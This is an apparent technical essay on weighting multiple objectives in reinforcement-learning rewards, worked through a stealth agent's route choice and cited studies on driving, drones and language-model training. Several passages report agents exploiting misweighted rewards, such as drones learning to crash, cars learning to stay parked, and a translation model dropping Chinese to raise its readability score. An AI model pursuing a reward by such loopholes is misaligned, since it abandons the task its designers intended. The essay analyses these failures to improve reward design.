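If every route doubles in length and the chances of detection stay the same, the routes take 20, 32 and 48 steps, and the thresholds double to 48 and 53.3. A weight of w = 25 selected the hedge in the original yard, but now the expected total penalty is 35 for the open route, 40.75 for the hedge and 49.25 for the tunnel, so the agent runs across the open ground.

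A longer crossing may also give the guards more chances to notice the agent. If each doubled route carries the same risk as running the original twice, with the two risks independent, the chances of detection rise to 0.84, 0.58 and 0.10. The hedge then beats the open route only when w is above 45.7 and the tunnel only when w is below 33.3, so no weight selects it.

Whether the change of route is a mistake depends on how the designer chose 25. If a detection is as bad for the designer as 25 extra steps, the open route is correct on the larger map, because avoiding a detection there takes 48 extra steps. But if the designer chose 25 because it produced the hedge route, the number reflects the original yard more than the designer's priorities.

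Trial and error tends to produce weights of the second kind. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed rewards for self-driving cars and asked researchers how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that answered had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues warn that this method can overfit the reward to the setting where the designer tests it.

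Designers can also measure time as a share of the shortest route. The thresholds then stay at 2.4 and 2.67 when the whole map doubles in size and the chances of detection stay the same. But each step on the larger map counts for half as much, which is wrong if the designer cares about actual time.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. If a designer wanted the hedge and chose w = 25, we can infer only that avoiding a detection is worth between 24 and 26.67 steps to them, because any weight in that range would have produced the same behaviour. On a new map, a five-step detour might lower the chance of detection by 0.20, which works out to 25 steps per detection avoided. An agent with w = 26.5 would take this detour, but an agent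 with w = 24.5 would not. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes the same problem in robotics, where several rewards may all produce the right behaviour in the training environments but only some of them work in the test environments.

Training on several maps at once doesn't solve the problem either. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the best policy for a given weight may differ between environments, and define the aim as the highest average score across them. Suppose the agent meets the original yard and the doubled one equally often, with w = 25 and the original detection chances. If it can tell them apart, it should take the hedge in the original yard and the open ground in the doubled one. If it can't, it should take the open ground in both, because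 that route has an average cost of 30, against 32.75 for the hedge.

### Units, frequency and size

The weight w in the cost formula is measured in steps per detection. If each step lasts half a second, w = 25 means 12.5 seconds per detection. If the designer runs the same yard at twice as many steps per second, the routes take 20, 32 and 48 steps, as on the doubled map, and w = 25 again selects the open ground. To keep the same trade-off, the weight has to double when the step rate doubles. Any discount factor also has to change, because a factor of 0.95 per step becomes about 0.975 when each step is half as long.

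The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, shows that a weight means little without its unit. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage. According to Knox and colleagues, damage runs from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car lowers the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. If damage ran into the millions, the same weight would produce a substantial penalty.

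How often a reward arrives matters as much as its size. The reward that Wang and colleagues used for urban driving in 2020 subtracts 50 points for a collision. A car that never moves loses about 10 points a second, mostly because it misses its target speed. Knox and colleagues calculate that such a car ends a 360-second episode on −3,711 points, while a car that drives well and crashes halfway ends on +175. The collision penalty is the largest for any single event, but it has almost no effect on the difference between these totals.

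The same accumulation can distort bonuses. In the tracking task of *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, the simulated person could earn the bonus many times in one trial, and smaller bonus weights worked better. The paper suggests that this was because the repeated bonuses added up to too much.

Some designers rescale each term before adding. Selvakumar and Bakolas (2020), in *Min-Max Q-Learning for Multi-Player Pursuit-Evasion Games*, simulate an evader that must reach a target before its pursuers catch it. In their version without learning, the evader's payoff at each moment combines the time until capture with a number between −1 and 1 measuring how directly the evader is heading to the target. They divide each capture time by the largest one among the current options, which brings the two parts to a similar size but also makes the exchange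 rate change during the game. An extra second counts for 0.05 when the longest capture time is 20 seconds, and for 0.5 when it is 2 seconds.

In the version that learns, Selvakumar and Bakolas define the heading reward as a rate, so the reward at each step does not depend on the length of the time step, though the number of rewards still does. The evader can earn up to 1 point at every step for heading towards the target, and loses 1 point only once if a pursuer catches it. With their discount factor of 0.9, a long run straight at the target is worth nearly 10 points, so the capture penalty is small by comparison. They also found that the trained evader made different moves from the same starting positions when they changed the ratio of the capture radius to the distance the evader covers per step.

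Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. Some conversion rates already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which gives a price for a small reduction in the risk of death. The conversion rates serve the same purpose as weights, but people outside the project can check them.

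### Changes that alter the best policy

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so their ranking stays the same, but it can still affect training. An entropy bonus, for example, does not grow with the rewards, so multiplying the rewards by ten in the earlier example raises the hedge's share of runs from 42% to 92%.

As with the cover bonus, adding a constant to the reward for every step matters when the agent controls how long the episode lasts, because it changes how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a detection. In the yard, the reward is −1 per step and −25 for detection. Adding 0.5 to every step halves the step penalty, so avoiding a detection is now worth 50 steps and the tunnel becomes the best route. Subtracting 1 from every step instead doubles the penalty, so avoiding a detection is worth only 12.5 steps and the open ground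 is best. Adding more than 1 makes the reward for every step positive, so the agent should hide forever. In Gao's gridworld, adding 0.05 to the step reward of −0.04 has the same effect, and a robot that was making its way carefully to the +1 exit now never leaves.

A constant that the agent receives exactly once per episode, whatever it does, changes nothing if it arrives at a fixed time.

### Discounting as a hidden charge for time

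Discounting penalises delay even without a step penalty, as in CoverNav and EnCoMP. Suppose the agent choosing among the three routes has a goal bonus of 100, a discount factor of 0.95 and no step penalty. For simplicity, the expected detection penalty is charged at the start, so discounting affects only the bonus.

| Route | Discounted goal bonus | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 59.9 | 59.9 − 0.60w |
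| Hedge | 44.0 | 44.0 − 0.35w |
| Tunnel | 29.2 | 29.2 − 0.05w |

Here w is in points, not steps. The hedge beats the open route only if w is above 63.4, and beats the tunnel only if w is below 49.4. No value of w satisfies both conditions, so the agent never chooses the hedge. It takes the open route when w is below about 55.8 and the tunnel when w is higher.

With discounting, the hedge is no longer the best route for any w, because each step removes 5% of the bonus's remaining value and later steps therefore remove fewer points. The six extra steps from the open route to the hedge remove an average of 2.6 points each, while the eight from the hedge to the tunnel remove an average of 1.9. A w large enough to make the hedge better than the open route should therefore make the tunnel better still. With a discount factor of 0.99 the effect is weaker, and the hedge is best only for w between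 21.2 and 21.9. A designer who changes the discount factor to make training more stable also changes how much a delay reduces the bonus, and has to choose w again.

*Learning to Recharge* (Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2023) shows how a discount factor can reverse the order of two penalties. Theile and colleagues trained simulated drones to survey patches of ground on a map, with stops to recharge. A drone gained 0.01 for each newly covered cell and lost 0.02 at every step. The researchers usually raised the discount factor from 0.99 towards 1 during training, so that the drone first learned to finish the survey and then to finish it quickly. Their software also blocked any action that would crash the drone or leave it unable to get back to a landing zone.

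In one experiment, Theile and colleagues relaxed or removed this protection. Entering a no-fly zone or running out of battery then incurred a 5-point penalty and ended the episode. Raising the discount factor made these less protected drones perform much worse. The researchers attribute this to the accumulated movement penalties overtaking the crash penalty, which made crashing the best strategy for a drone that could not yet finish the survey reliably.

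Ignoring coverage rewards, the total discounted penalty for flying forever without finishing is 0.02/(1 − γ), which is 2 points at a discount factor of 0.99, 5 points at 0.996 and 20 points at 0.999. Above 0.996, this penalty is larger than the one for crashing immediately. On the paper's standard schedule, the discount factor passes 0.996 after about 8 million of the 120 million training steps.

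Theile and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. They fixed the discount factor at 0.99 for the comparison, which made crashing worse than waiting, but the three drones trained with no blocked actions still did not learn to do the job. Two stayed on the ground, and the third flew out and never returned to recharge.

Theile and colleagues note that a low discount factor often makes a drone favour early coverage at the expense of finishing sooner. In their main experiments, with the full protection in place, drones trained with a rising discount factor ended up needing fewer steps than drones trained at a constant 0.99.

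### Working out the risk a reward accepts

Because the numbers in a reward imply a price for risk, a designer can calculate that price before training and ask whether anyone would agree to it. Knox and colleagues do this with three outcomes: a safe default, a gamble that succeeds and the same gamble when it fails. For a car, these are staying parked, arriving, and crashing halfway. They then find the probability of success p at which the gamble and the default have the same expected return:

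return(parked) = p × return(arrive) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

They call this the indifference point. If the chance of arriving is higher than p, driving earns a higher expected return than staying parked.

In 2018, Isele and colleagues published a reward for crossing intersections. It has a penalty of 0.01 for each 0.2-second step, a penalty of 10 for a crash and a bonus of 1 for reaching the goal. A car that stays parked runs out of time after 100 steps and scores −1. Assuming a successful crossing takes 20 steps, it scores 0.8, and a crash halfway scores −10.1. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the probability of a successful crossing is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. A car that crashes on 16% of its crossings therefore still has a higher expected score if it drives. With crossings of about 20 metres, the break-even point corresponds to one collision every 0.11 km.

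These sums leave out discounting, although Isele and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99. Applying that factor at every step raises the indifference point only to about 0.87.

Knox and colleagues could run the check on nine published rewards. In seven of them, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked, so the reward favours driving however likely a crash is. The two exceptions were Isele and colleagues' reward and that of a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive. LeTS-Drive's reward was the strictest, with an indifference point of 0.962, which corresponds to a collision every 1.02 km. (The paper prints a crash return of −516 for LeTS-Drive, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which yields 0.962.) By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, even this reward would favour driving over parking for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American.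 One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

The drunk teenager has roughly one collision every 2,000 km, or every 100,000 crossings. Arriving is worth 1.8 points more than staying parked, so correcting the intersection reward to match that collision rate would mean raising the crash penalty from 10 points to about 180,000.

A beginner facing such a penalty can learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues accept this, but argue that the reward should describe the task and not the learner's current skill. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Reward design still seems to get little of this scrutiny. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, reports that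 designers pay too little attention to how they combine conflicting objectives.

In the guarded yard with w = 25, the tunnel's total penalty is 25.25. A ten-step dash has a penalty of 10 + 25 × (chance of detection), so the two are equal when that chance is 0.61. With the weight that selects the hedge, a dash with a 60% chance of detection therefore scores better than a tunnel with a 5% chance. Many stealth-game designers would object to that. If the designer would accept the dash over the tunnel only when its chance of detection is below 0.20, w has to be 14/0.15, or about 93, and the agent takes the tunnel.

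A designer who insists on the hedge must believe that six extra steps are worth a 0.25 reduction in the chance of detection, but that eight more are not worth a further 0.30 reduction. Someone who likes the hedge just as a middle course may not believe this, and may want a kind of compromise that a penalty per detection does not describe.

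## Compromises that no choice of weights selects

Suppose the guards in the yard change position, and the hedge's chance of detection rises from 0.35 to 0.37. The hedge still takes 16 steps, and neither of the other routes is both shorter and safer. A designer might reasonably still want the hedge, but no weight will select it. It scores higher than the open route only if w is above 6/0.23, or about 26.1, and higher than the tunnel only if w is below 8/0.32, which is 25.

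| w | Open | Hedge (0.37) | Tunnel | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25.00 | 25.25 | 25.25 | Open |
| 25.45 | 25.27 | 25.42 | 25.27 | Open and tunnel tie |
| 26.09 | 25.65 | 25.65 | 25.30 | Tunnel |

The hedge comes closest to being selected at the weight where the other two routes tie, but it still scores about 0.15 of a step worse than they do. The gap is small only because the hedge's chance of detection, 0.37, is just above the limit for selection. Some weight selects a 16-step route only if its chance of detection is below 0.364, although the route is Pareto-optimal among single routes at any chance below 0.60.

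### The geometry and the proof

We can plot each route as a point on a chart, with steps along the bottom and the chance of detection up the side, so that better outcomes lie towards the bottom left. For a given w, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and lines with lower totals run parallel to it, nearer the bottom left. The best route is the last one the line touches as it slides in that direction. Changing w only changes the tilt of the line.

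At 16 steps, the straight line from the open route to the tunnel is at a detection chance of 0.364. The original hedge, at 0.35, was below this line, so a sliding line with the right tilt touched it last. The modified hedge is just above the straight line, so a sliding line of any tilt touches either the open route or the tunnel last.

An agent that chooses the tunnel with probability 3/7 and the open route with probability 4/7 takes 16 steps on average and has a 0.364 chance of detection, so its average cost is 16 + 0.364w. The hedge has a cost of 16 + 0.37w, which is higher for every positive w. The mixture's cost is a weighted average of the two routes' costs, so at least one of the routes has a cost no higher than the mixture's, and therefore lower than the hedge's.

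The argument works for any number of policies and objectives. If an outcome lies strictly inside the convex hull, the hull contains another outcome that is slightly better on every objective. This outcome is a mixture of corners, so its weighted total is an average of the corners' totals, and at least one corner has a total at least as high. A weighted sum therefore always reaches its maximum at a corner and never strictly inside the hull.

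In the yard, the hull of the three routes alone is a thin triangle. The modified hedge is one of its corners, but it lies on the side facing more steps and more risk, where positive weights never select anything. If the agent can also wander for 40 steps until a guard is certain to detect it, the hull expands to include that outcome and the hedge falls inside. Roijers and colleagues note that researchers who study multiple objectives often use "convex hull" more narrowly, to mean only the policies that are best under some weights.

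### Early statements of the problem

This limitation was known in engineering optimisation before reinforcement-learning researchers studied it. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, call it "well-known" that weighted sums reach all parts of the Pareto front only when the front is convex, meaning that it has no dents. They give a geometrical argument for this and explain a second drawback, which is that even on a convex front, evenly spaced weights usually produce unevenly spaced outcomes. This happens because each weight corresponds to a slope of the front, and the slope may change quickly in one place and hardly at all in another.

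In the original yard, with the hedge at 0.35 and the two weights rescaled to add up to 1, the hedge is best only when the stealth term's share lies between 0.960 and 0.964. A designer who tries shares of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 finds the open route ten times and the tunnel once. Increments of 0.01 do little better, since they produce only a tie between the hedge and the open route, at 0.96. The range is this narrow partly because step counts run into the tens while a probability never exceeds 1. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, warn that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small.

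Better units or a finer grid would find the original hedge but not the modified one. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) brought this problem to reinforcement learning in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, which introduced three benchmark tasks with known Pareto fronts. They argued that a learning system should produce a set of solutions approximating the front.

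Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If that site holds less of each mineral than the site with only that mineral, it may lie inside the convex hull, and then no prices for the two minerals would make it the best choice.

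### The case for randomising

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the agent doesn't need the hedge. The agent could instead follow the mixture used in the proof, which on average takes the same 16 steps as the modified hedge, with a 0.364 chance of detection instead of 0.37. If the agent takes the tunnel slightly less often, with probability 0.42 for example, it beats the modified hedge on both counts, with an average of 15.9 steps and a 0.369 chance of detection. So once the designer allows randomised policies, the modified hedge is no longer Pareto-optimal, and it is correct that no choice of weights selects it.

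The agent doesn't need to flip a coin, because it could take the tunnel on three of every seven runs on a fixed schedule. Roijers and colleagues retell a 1982 example of this, in which an agent chooses repeatedly, forever, among three actions that give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. Alternating between the first two actions beats always choosing the third on both objectives if the discount factor is above 0.5.

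Learned policies usually randomise at every step rather than by one coin toss at the start of each run. They are stationary, which means that the probabilities depend only on the current state. It is less obvious that such policies can reproduce every average, because changing the probabilities in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the others. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the outcomes of stationary policies form a convex set for problems with finitely many states and actions. Many researchers had believed for more than a decade that these outcomes formed an irregular shape.

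One of their two proofs uses a table of visits. For every state and action, the table records the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Each objective's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward, so averaging two tables averages the returns on every objective. A table is achievable if its counts balance, meaning that the agent leaves each state as often as it starts or arrives there, after allowing for the discount. The average of two balanced tables also balances.

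Dividing the counts in the averaged table turns it back into a policy. If the agent visits a junction 10 times and turns left on 4 of those visits, the policy turns left there with probability 0.4. So for any two outcomes, some stationary policy achieves their average. Lu and colleagues trace the convexity of these tables to older work on constrained decision problems.

The probability of choosing a route at a junction can differ from the share of time the agent spends on that route. For example, if an agent crosses the yard repeatedly and is meant to spend half its time in the open and half in the tunnel, it must choose the open route on 24 of every 34 crossings (71%), because those crossings are shorter. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives a general formula for this correction.

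They also prove that every corner of the set of outcomes belongs to a deterministic policy, and that randomising in a single state is enough to join neighbouring corners on the front. In the yard, that state is the start, where the routes split. Li and colleagues had found almost the same structure in discounted problems. With two objectives, the front is a chain of straight lines between neighbouring deterministic policies.

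A front of this shape has no dents, so every Pareto-optimal policy on it is optimal for some choice of weights. Lu and colleagues conclude that linear scalarisation is not what stops algorithms from finding good compromises. In *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a weighted sum finds only the convex hull, but cite the theorem to justify using one. The theorem covers finite problems and the full set of stationary policies. Their simulated robots have continuous states and actions, and their neural networks can represent only some policies, so the theorem makes their choice plausible but does not prove it sound.

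Randomising can also help when the designer's score is not a weighted sum. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for scores that favour balance between the objectives, mixtures can reach fairer average outcomes than any single deterministic policy.

According to Roijers and colleagues, a designer who allows randomised policies or wants a weighted sum needs only the corners of the hull. Points in the dents matter only if the designer rules out randomisation and has non-linear preferences.

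### What a learner returns at the tie

The theorem guarantees a weight at which the 3/7 mixture is optimal, but training with that weight need not produce the mixture. In the yard that weight is 14/0.55, or 25.4545…, and at that weight the open route, the tunnel and every mixture of the two have the same total penalty, 25.27. The reward therefore does not favour choosing the tunnel with probability 3/7 over choosing it always or never. The best choice switches from the open route to the tunnel between weights of 25.45 and 25.46.

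Lu and colleagues recognise this. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms favour deterministic policies. Q-learning, for example, estimates the return from each action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate, so when routes tie, small errors in the estimates decide which one it returns. Almost every weight also corresponds to a corner of the hull. A designer is unlikely to know the exceptional weights in advance, and a tiny numerical error would be enough to miss them. Even with exactly the right weight, the algorithm could return any policy on the tied edge. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also criticise this lack of control in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, and add that the theorem does not generally hold if the agent must follow a deterministic policy.

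As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose adding a bonus for randomness, such as the entropy bonus that smooths the jumps between routes. The bonus bends the straight edges of the front into a curve, so each weight has its own best outcome and a small change in weight produces a small change in outcome. In the modified yard, with w at the tie and a bonus weight of one step, the agent takes the open route on 35% of runs, the tunnel on 35% and the hedge on 30%. It averages 16.7 steps with a 0.339 chance of detection, which is slightly higher than the chance for the best mixture of open route and tunnel with the same average length.

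Lu and colleagues tested an algorithm with this bonus on four simulated robots, against three versions of earlier methods based on weighted sums. The algorithm scored consistently higher, and its scores varied less between runs than those of the closest comparison, with five random seeds per method. They varied the strength of the bonus on only one robot, where the largest setting lowered the final score because it made the agent maximise something noticeably different from the original reward.

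A designer who wants the 3/7 mixture can get it without using the critical weight. An agent trained with w = 20 takes the open route, and one trained with w = 30 takes the tunnel. The designer can then choose between the two agents with a biased coin before each run, but has to set the coin's bias separately because the weights don't determine it.

### Averages and single runs

A good average is not enough if every run has to go well. Suppose a gate at the far side closes after 20 steps. The hedge and the mixture both take 16 steps on average, but the hedge gets the agent through every time, while the mixture leaves it outside on the 43% of runs when the coin toss selects the tunnel.

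Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Under Stochastic State Transitions*, describe a very similar case. A spaceship must carry a shipment to another planet and return with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow, safe path, a quicker path with a 10% risk of failure, or a teleporter with a 15% risk. The designer wants the fastest plan that succeeds at least 88% of the time. These are the relevant plans:

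| Plan | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Teleporter out, safe path back | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Quicker path out, safe path back | 0.90 | 14.5 |
| Safe path both ways | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| Mixture of the first plan (65%) and the third (35%) | 0.9025 | 13.2 |

The middle plan is the best deterministic choice, but no weights select it. It beats the teleporter plan only if a successful mission is worth more than 120 units of time, and it beats the safe plan only if a successful mission is worth less than 75. The mixture of the other two plans is faster and more reliable on average than the middle plan. But Vamplew and colleagues caution that policies whose results vary so widely may be unsuitable, and that the more consistent results of a deterministic policy may be preferable for many problems.

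They also distinguish between scoring the average outcome of many runs and averaging the scores of single runs. The two are always equal for a weighted sum, so no choice of weights can express a preference for consistency. A designer who cares about the gate, or who wants a game character to look equally careful every time, needs to change something other than the weights.

Changing one reward term is sometimes enough to select a compromise, such as the modified hedge, that no weight on the original two terms selects. Suppose the designer wants to penalise long runs more than proportionally, so the penalty rises from 1 to 1.1 per step after the sixteenth step. The tunnel's 24 steps then incur a penalty of 24.8, and the modified hedge is the best route for any w between 26.1 and 27.5. At w = 27 its total penalty is 25.99, against 26.15 for the tunnel and 26.20 for the open route, so it also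 beats any mixture of the two. The agent must now track how many steps it has taken, but the reward is still a single sum.

### Deep Sea Treasure

Most experiments on this problem use Deep Sea Treasure, a small gridworld in which a submarine looks for treasure and loses a point for every step. The nearest of the ten treasures is worth 1 and takes one step to reach, while the farthest is worth 124 and takes 19. In the usual "concave" version, every treasure is a Pareto-optimal trade between value and time, but on a plot of value against time, the middle eight fall well below the straight line joining the nearest and the farthest. The treasure worth 16, for example, takes nine steps. A submarine that chooses between the nearest and the farthest by a fair coin toss collects 62.5 in ten steps on average, although half of its dives bring back only 1.

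Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared three methods on this version. The first was Q-learning with a weighted sum, which they ran under 11 weightings, raising one objective's share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The second used the same weightings but replaced the sum with Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. The third, Pareto Q-learning, needs no weights because it keeps a set of undominated outcomes for each action. Each training run lasted 400,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten random seeds.

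| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume | Distance from the true front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 | 4.12 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 | 3.61 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 | 0.14 |
| True front | 10 | 801.8 | 0 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest and farthest treasures, as expected from the proof. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, the four weightings that put at most 0.3 on treasure favour the nearest one and the other seven favour the farthest. Trying more weightings would not have found any other treasures. *gTLO* (2022) reports the same two extreme solutions for a weighted-sum method that uses a deep neural network. Chebyshev scalarisation can in principle find solutions in the dent, but Shah and Jeewa's version added only one solution, which varied between runs.

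Pareto Q-learning did even better than the table suggests. The one solution it missed was the treasure worth 24, which takes 13 steps to reach. After discounting, that treasure has a value of 6.78 and a time penalty of 7.46. The treasure worth 16 has a discounted value of 6.89 and a time penalty of 6.13, so it is better on both objectives. The missed solution is therefore Pareto-optimal only without discounting. Pareto Q-learning found all nine solutions that are Pareto-optimal in the discounted scores Shah and Jeewa used.

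The hypervolume scores hide most of the difference between the methods. Hypervolume measures the area of the chart that the solutions dominate, starting from a deliberately poor reference point, which here is no treasure and a time cost of 50. Because that point is so far away, the farthest treasure alone covers 96% of the area that the whole front covers. The weighted sum scores 97% with two solutions, and seven more add only 3%. A designer who saw only this score could easily conclude that the weighted sum had found nearly everything. (An appendix to the study gives the full hypervolume as 854, but the discounted treasures add up to the table's 801.8.)

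Some fronts are less extreme. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) describes a version with a third objective, in which 9 of the 25 solutions on the front lie inside the convex hull. Weights could in principle select the other 16.

Shah and Jeewa's other test, Four-Room, also has three objectives. The agent walks through a gridworld and collects three kinds of shapes on the way to a goal. The weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarisation, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49. It also found three more solutions, although the counts are 14 and 11 in the paper's text and 12 and 9 in its table. Each method had 64 weightings, so most must have produced a repeated solution or none worth keeping.

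Nobody knows the true front for Four-Room, and Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states and actions, so it is unclear how many solutions either method missed. The weighted sum's solutions clustered around collecting one kind of shape, while Chebyshev's were more spread out. The result still qualifies the lesson from Deep Sea Treasure, because a method that can find solutions in dents may do worse overall on a front that has other kinds of solution.

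In both environments, the methods that used weights also lost solutions they had found during training. The shape of the front cannot explain the loss of a solution that some weighting favoured.

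## Why training can miss the behaviour the weights favour

Even when the weights give the highest return to the behaviour the designer wants, the agent still has to find that behaviour by trial and error. In most of the studies below, the agent makes a batch of attempts and the algorithm computes an advantage for each action, which measures how much better or worse than average things went. The algorithm then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. An agent trained this way learns nothing about behaviour it never tries, and very little about differences that are small compared with the noise in a batch.

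### Hiding before the goal is found

Suppose a reward has a goal bonus of 100, a detection penalty of 25 and no time penalty. A skilled agent on the hedge route earns 100 − 0.35 × 25, or about 91, while an agent that never leaves its hiding place earns 0. This reward therefore favours the hedge route over hiding, unlike the earlier ones that made hiding the best policy. But if a beginner that leaves cover reaches the goal once in 200 runs and is detected on 60% of them, leaving cover earns it 0.5 − 15 = −14.5 on average, so the algorithm makes leaving cover less likely. The beginner would have to reach the goal on 15% of its runs to break even, but it gets less practice as it hides more.

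The agent also receives the penalty far more often than the bonus. A batch of 64 runs contains about 38 detections but has a 73% chance of containing no arrivals at the goal. Most updates therefore contain plenty of information about guards and none about the goal. Raising the bonus to 3,000 would make the beginner break even on average, but 73% of batches would still contain no bonus.

*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same problem in a walking robot. A four-legged robot rewarded for moving at a commanded speed may learn to stand still, because standing still avoids several penalties. The remedy was to multiply all the penalties by a factor that rose from 0 to 1 during training. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for collision penalties. It changes only the path that training takes, because the robot still ends up training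 on the full reward.

In the yard, an agent trained this way may be so used to the open route when the detection penalty reaches full strength that it rarely tries the tunnel. Evidence on such schedules is mixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) proposes a two-stage schedule. It cites one earlier study in which training on the full reward from the start led to poor solutions, and another in which a three-stage schedule was largely ineffective.

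Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (*CaRL*, 2025) produced this kind of failure without changing the reward. They trained simulated cars on a popular reward that adds terms for speed, position and orientation. The cars averaged 34 out of 100 on a driving score when each update used a batch of 256 samples, but only 2 when the batch was 1,024. On many routes they had learned not to drive, which earned good position and orientation rewards but a poor speed reward. This is a local optimum, a behaviour that small changes make worse even though a very different behaviour would be much better. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger batches smooth out the noise that would otherwise help the agent escape.

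Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a reward for the share of the route completed, which is reduced while the car breaks softer rules such as the speed limit. A collision ends the episode. With this reward, the larger batch raised the score from 21 to 38. The new reward changes which behaviour is optimal as well as how training reaches it. They also kept the extra penalty for a collision at 1 point, compared with 100 for a full route, so that starting to drive would not lower the reward early in training. Knox and colleagues' calculations would imply a far larger penalty.

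In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how learners handle rare rewards and local optima. In its 19 problems, an agent divides a simulated city's resources among competing demands. Their own learner takes the weights as an input and scores outcomes with a smoothed form of Chebyshev scalarisation, so its optimum can differ from that of a weighted sum. They trained it for up to a million steps, with five random seeds.

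On the simplest problem, the learner covered the full hypervolume of the true front. On a problem with sparse rewards, it covered 28% on average, results varied widely between seeds, and none of the three other methods did better. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an objective with no reward until the agent has produced more than five units. An agent may stop after a few units and waste the resources. In a stealth game, the equivalent is crossing half the yard and turning back.

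Many of the learner's outcomes on the sparse problem scored zero on one objective and less than they could have on the other. Dents in the Pareto front cannot explain these outcomes, because a better outcome was available and any score that rises with both objectives would rank it higher. On another problem, the learner got stuck in local optima and covered 60% of the hypervolume, while another method covered 91%. GraphAllocBench tests learners but doesn't change which behaviour is optimal or how training gets there.

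### Large and noisy terms

At w = 25 in the original yard, the total penalty for a run along the hedge is 16 if the agent escapes notice and 41 if it doesn't. For a run across the open ground, it is 10 or 35. The hedge's average penalty is only 0.25 lower, so the agent would need about 18,700 runs on each route before the difference reached two standard errors. If the simulator provides each route's chance of detection, the designer can replace the detection penalty with 25 times that chance on every run. This removes the noise, all of which comes from detection, without changing the averages or the optimum.

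Studies of language models have examined noise and scale most closely, usually with the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, as a stealth agent might make several attempts from the same starting position. GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of those totals, a measure of their spread.

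Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards in large groups, the correlation between a reward and this learning signal equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the total reward's standard deviation. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. A version of GRPO without the division has the same correlations, so the division does not cause this imbalance. MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

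In the MO-GRPO paper's first test, an agent chose repeatedly among 50 options and received three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. On average, all three rewards ranked the options in the same order, so the same option was best under any positive weights. GRPO nevertheless learned the less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. By the paper's formulas, when the agent picks options at random, real differences between them make up about 9% of the variance in the summed reward. Normalising each reward before summing raises this to about 84% without changing which option is best.

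Ichihara and colleagues also ran translation experiments that look similar but show something different. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability.

| Model | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Output not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 2.44 | 3.13 | 14.7% |
| GRPO | 0.62 | 2.98 | 3.60 | 68.7% |
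| MO-GRPO | 0.71 | 2.55 | 3.26 | 5.6% |

The model trained with GRPO had mostly stopped writing Chinese, which raised its readability score. Ichihara and colleagues count this as a failure of GRPO, but the model scored higher on the raw sum than the one trained with MO-GRPO, as was true in all five of their comparisons across models and languages. GRPO raised the sum as intended, but the sum was the wrong target. In this experiment, MO-GRPO gave better translations because it changed the target, and therefore the optimum.

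Fixing the reward worked almost as well. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for non-Chinese output, the share of such output fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO.

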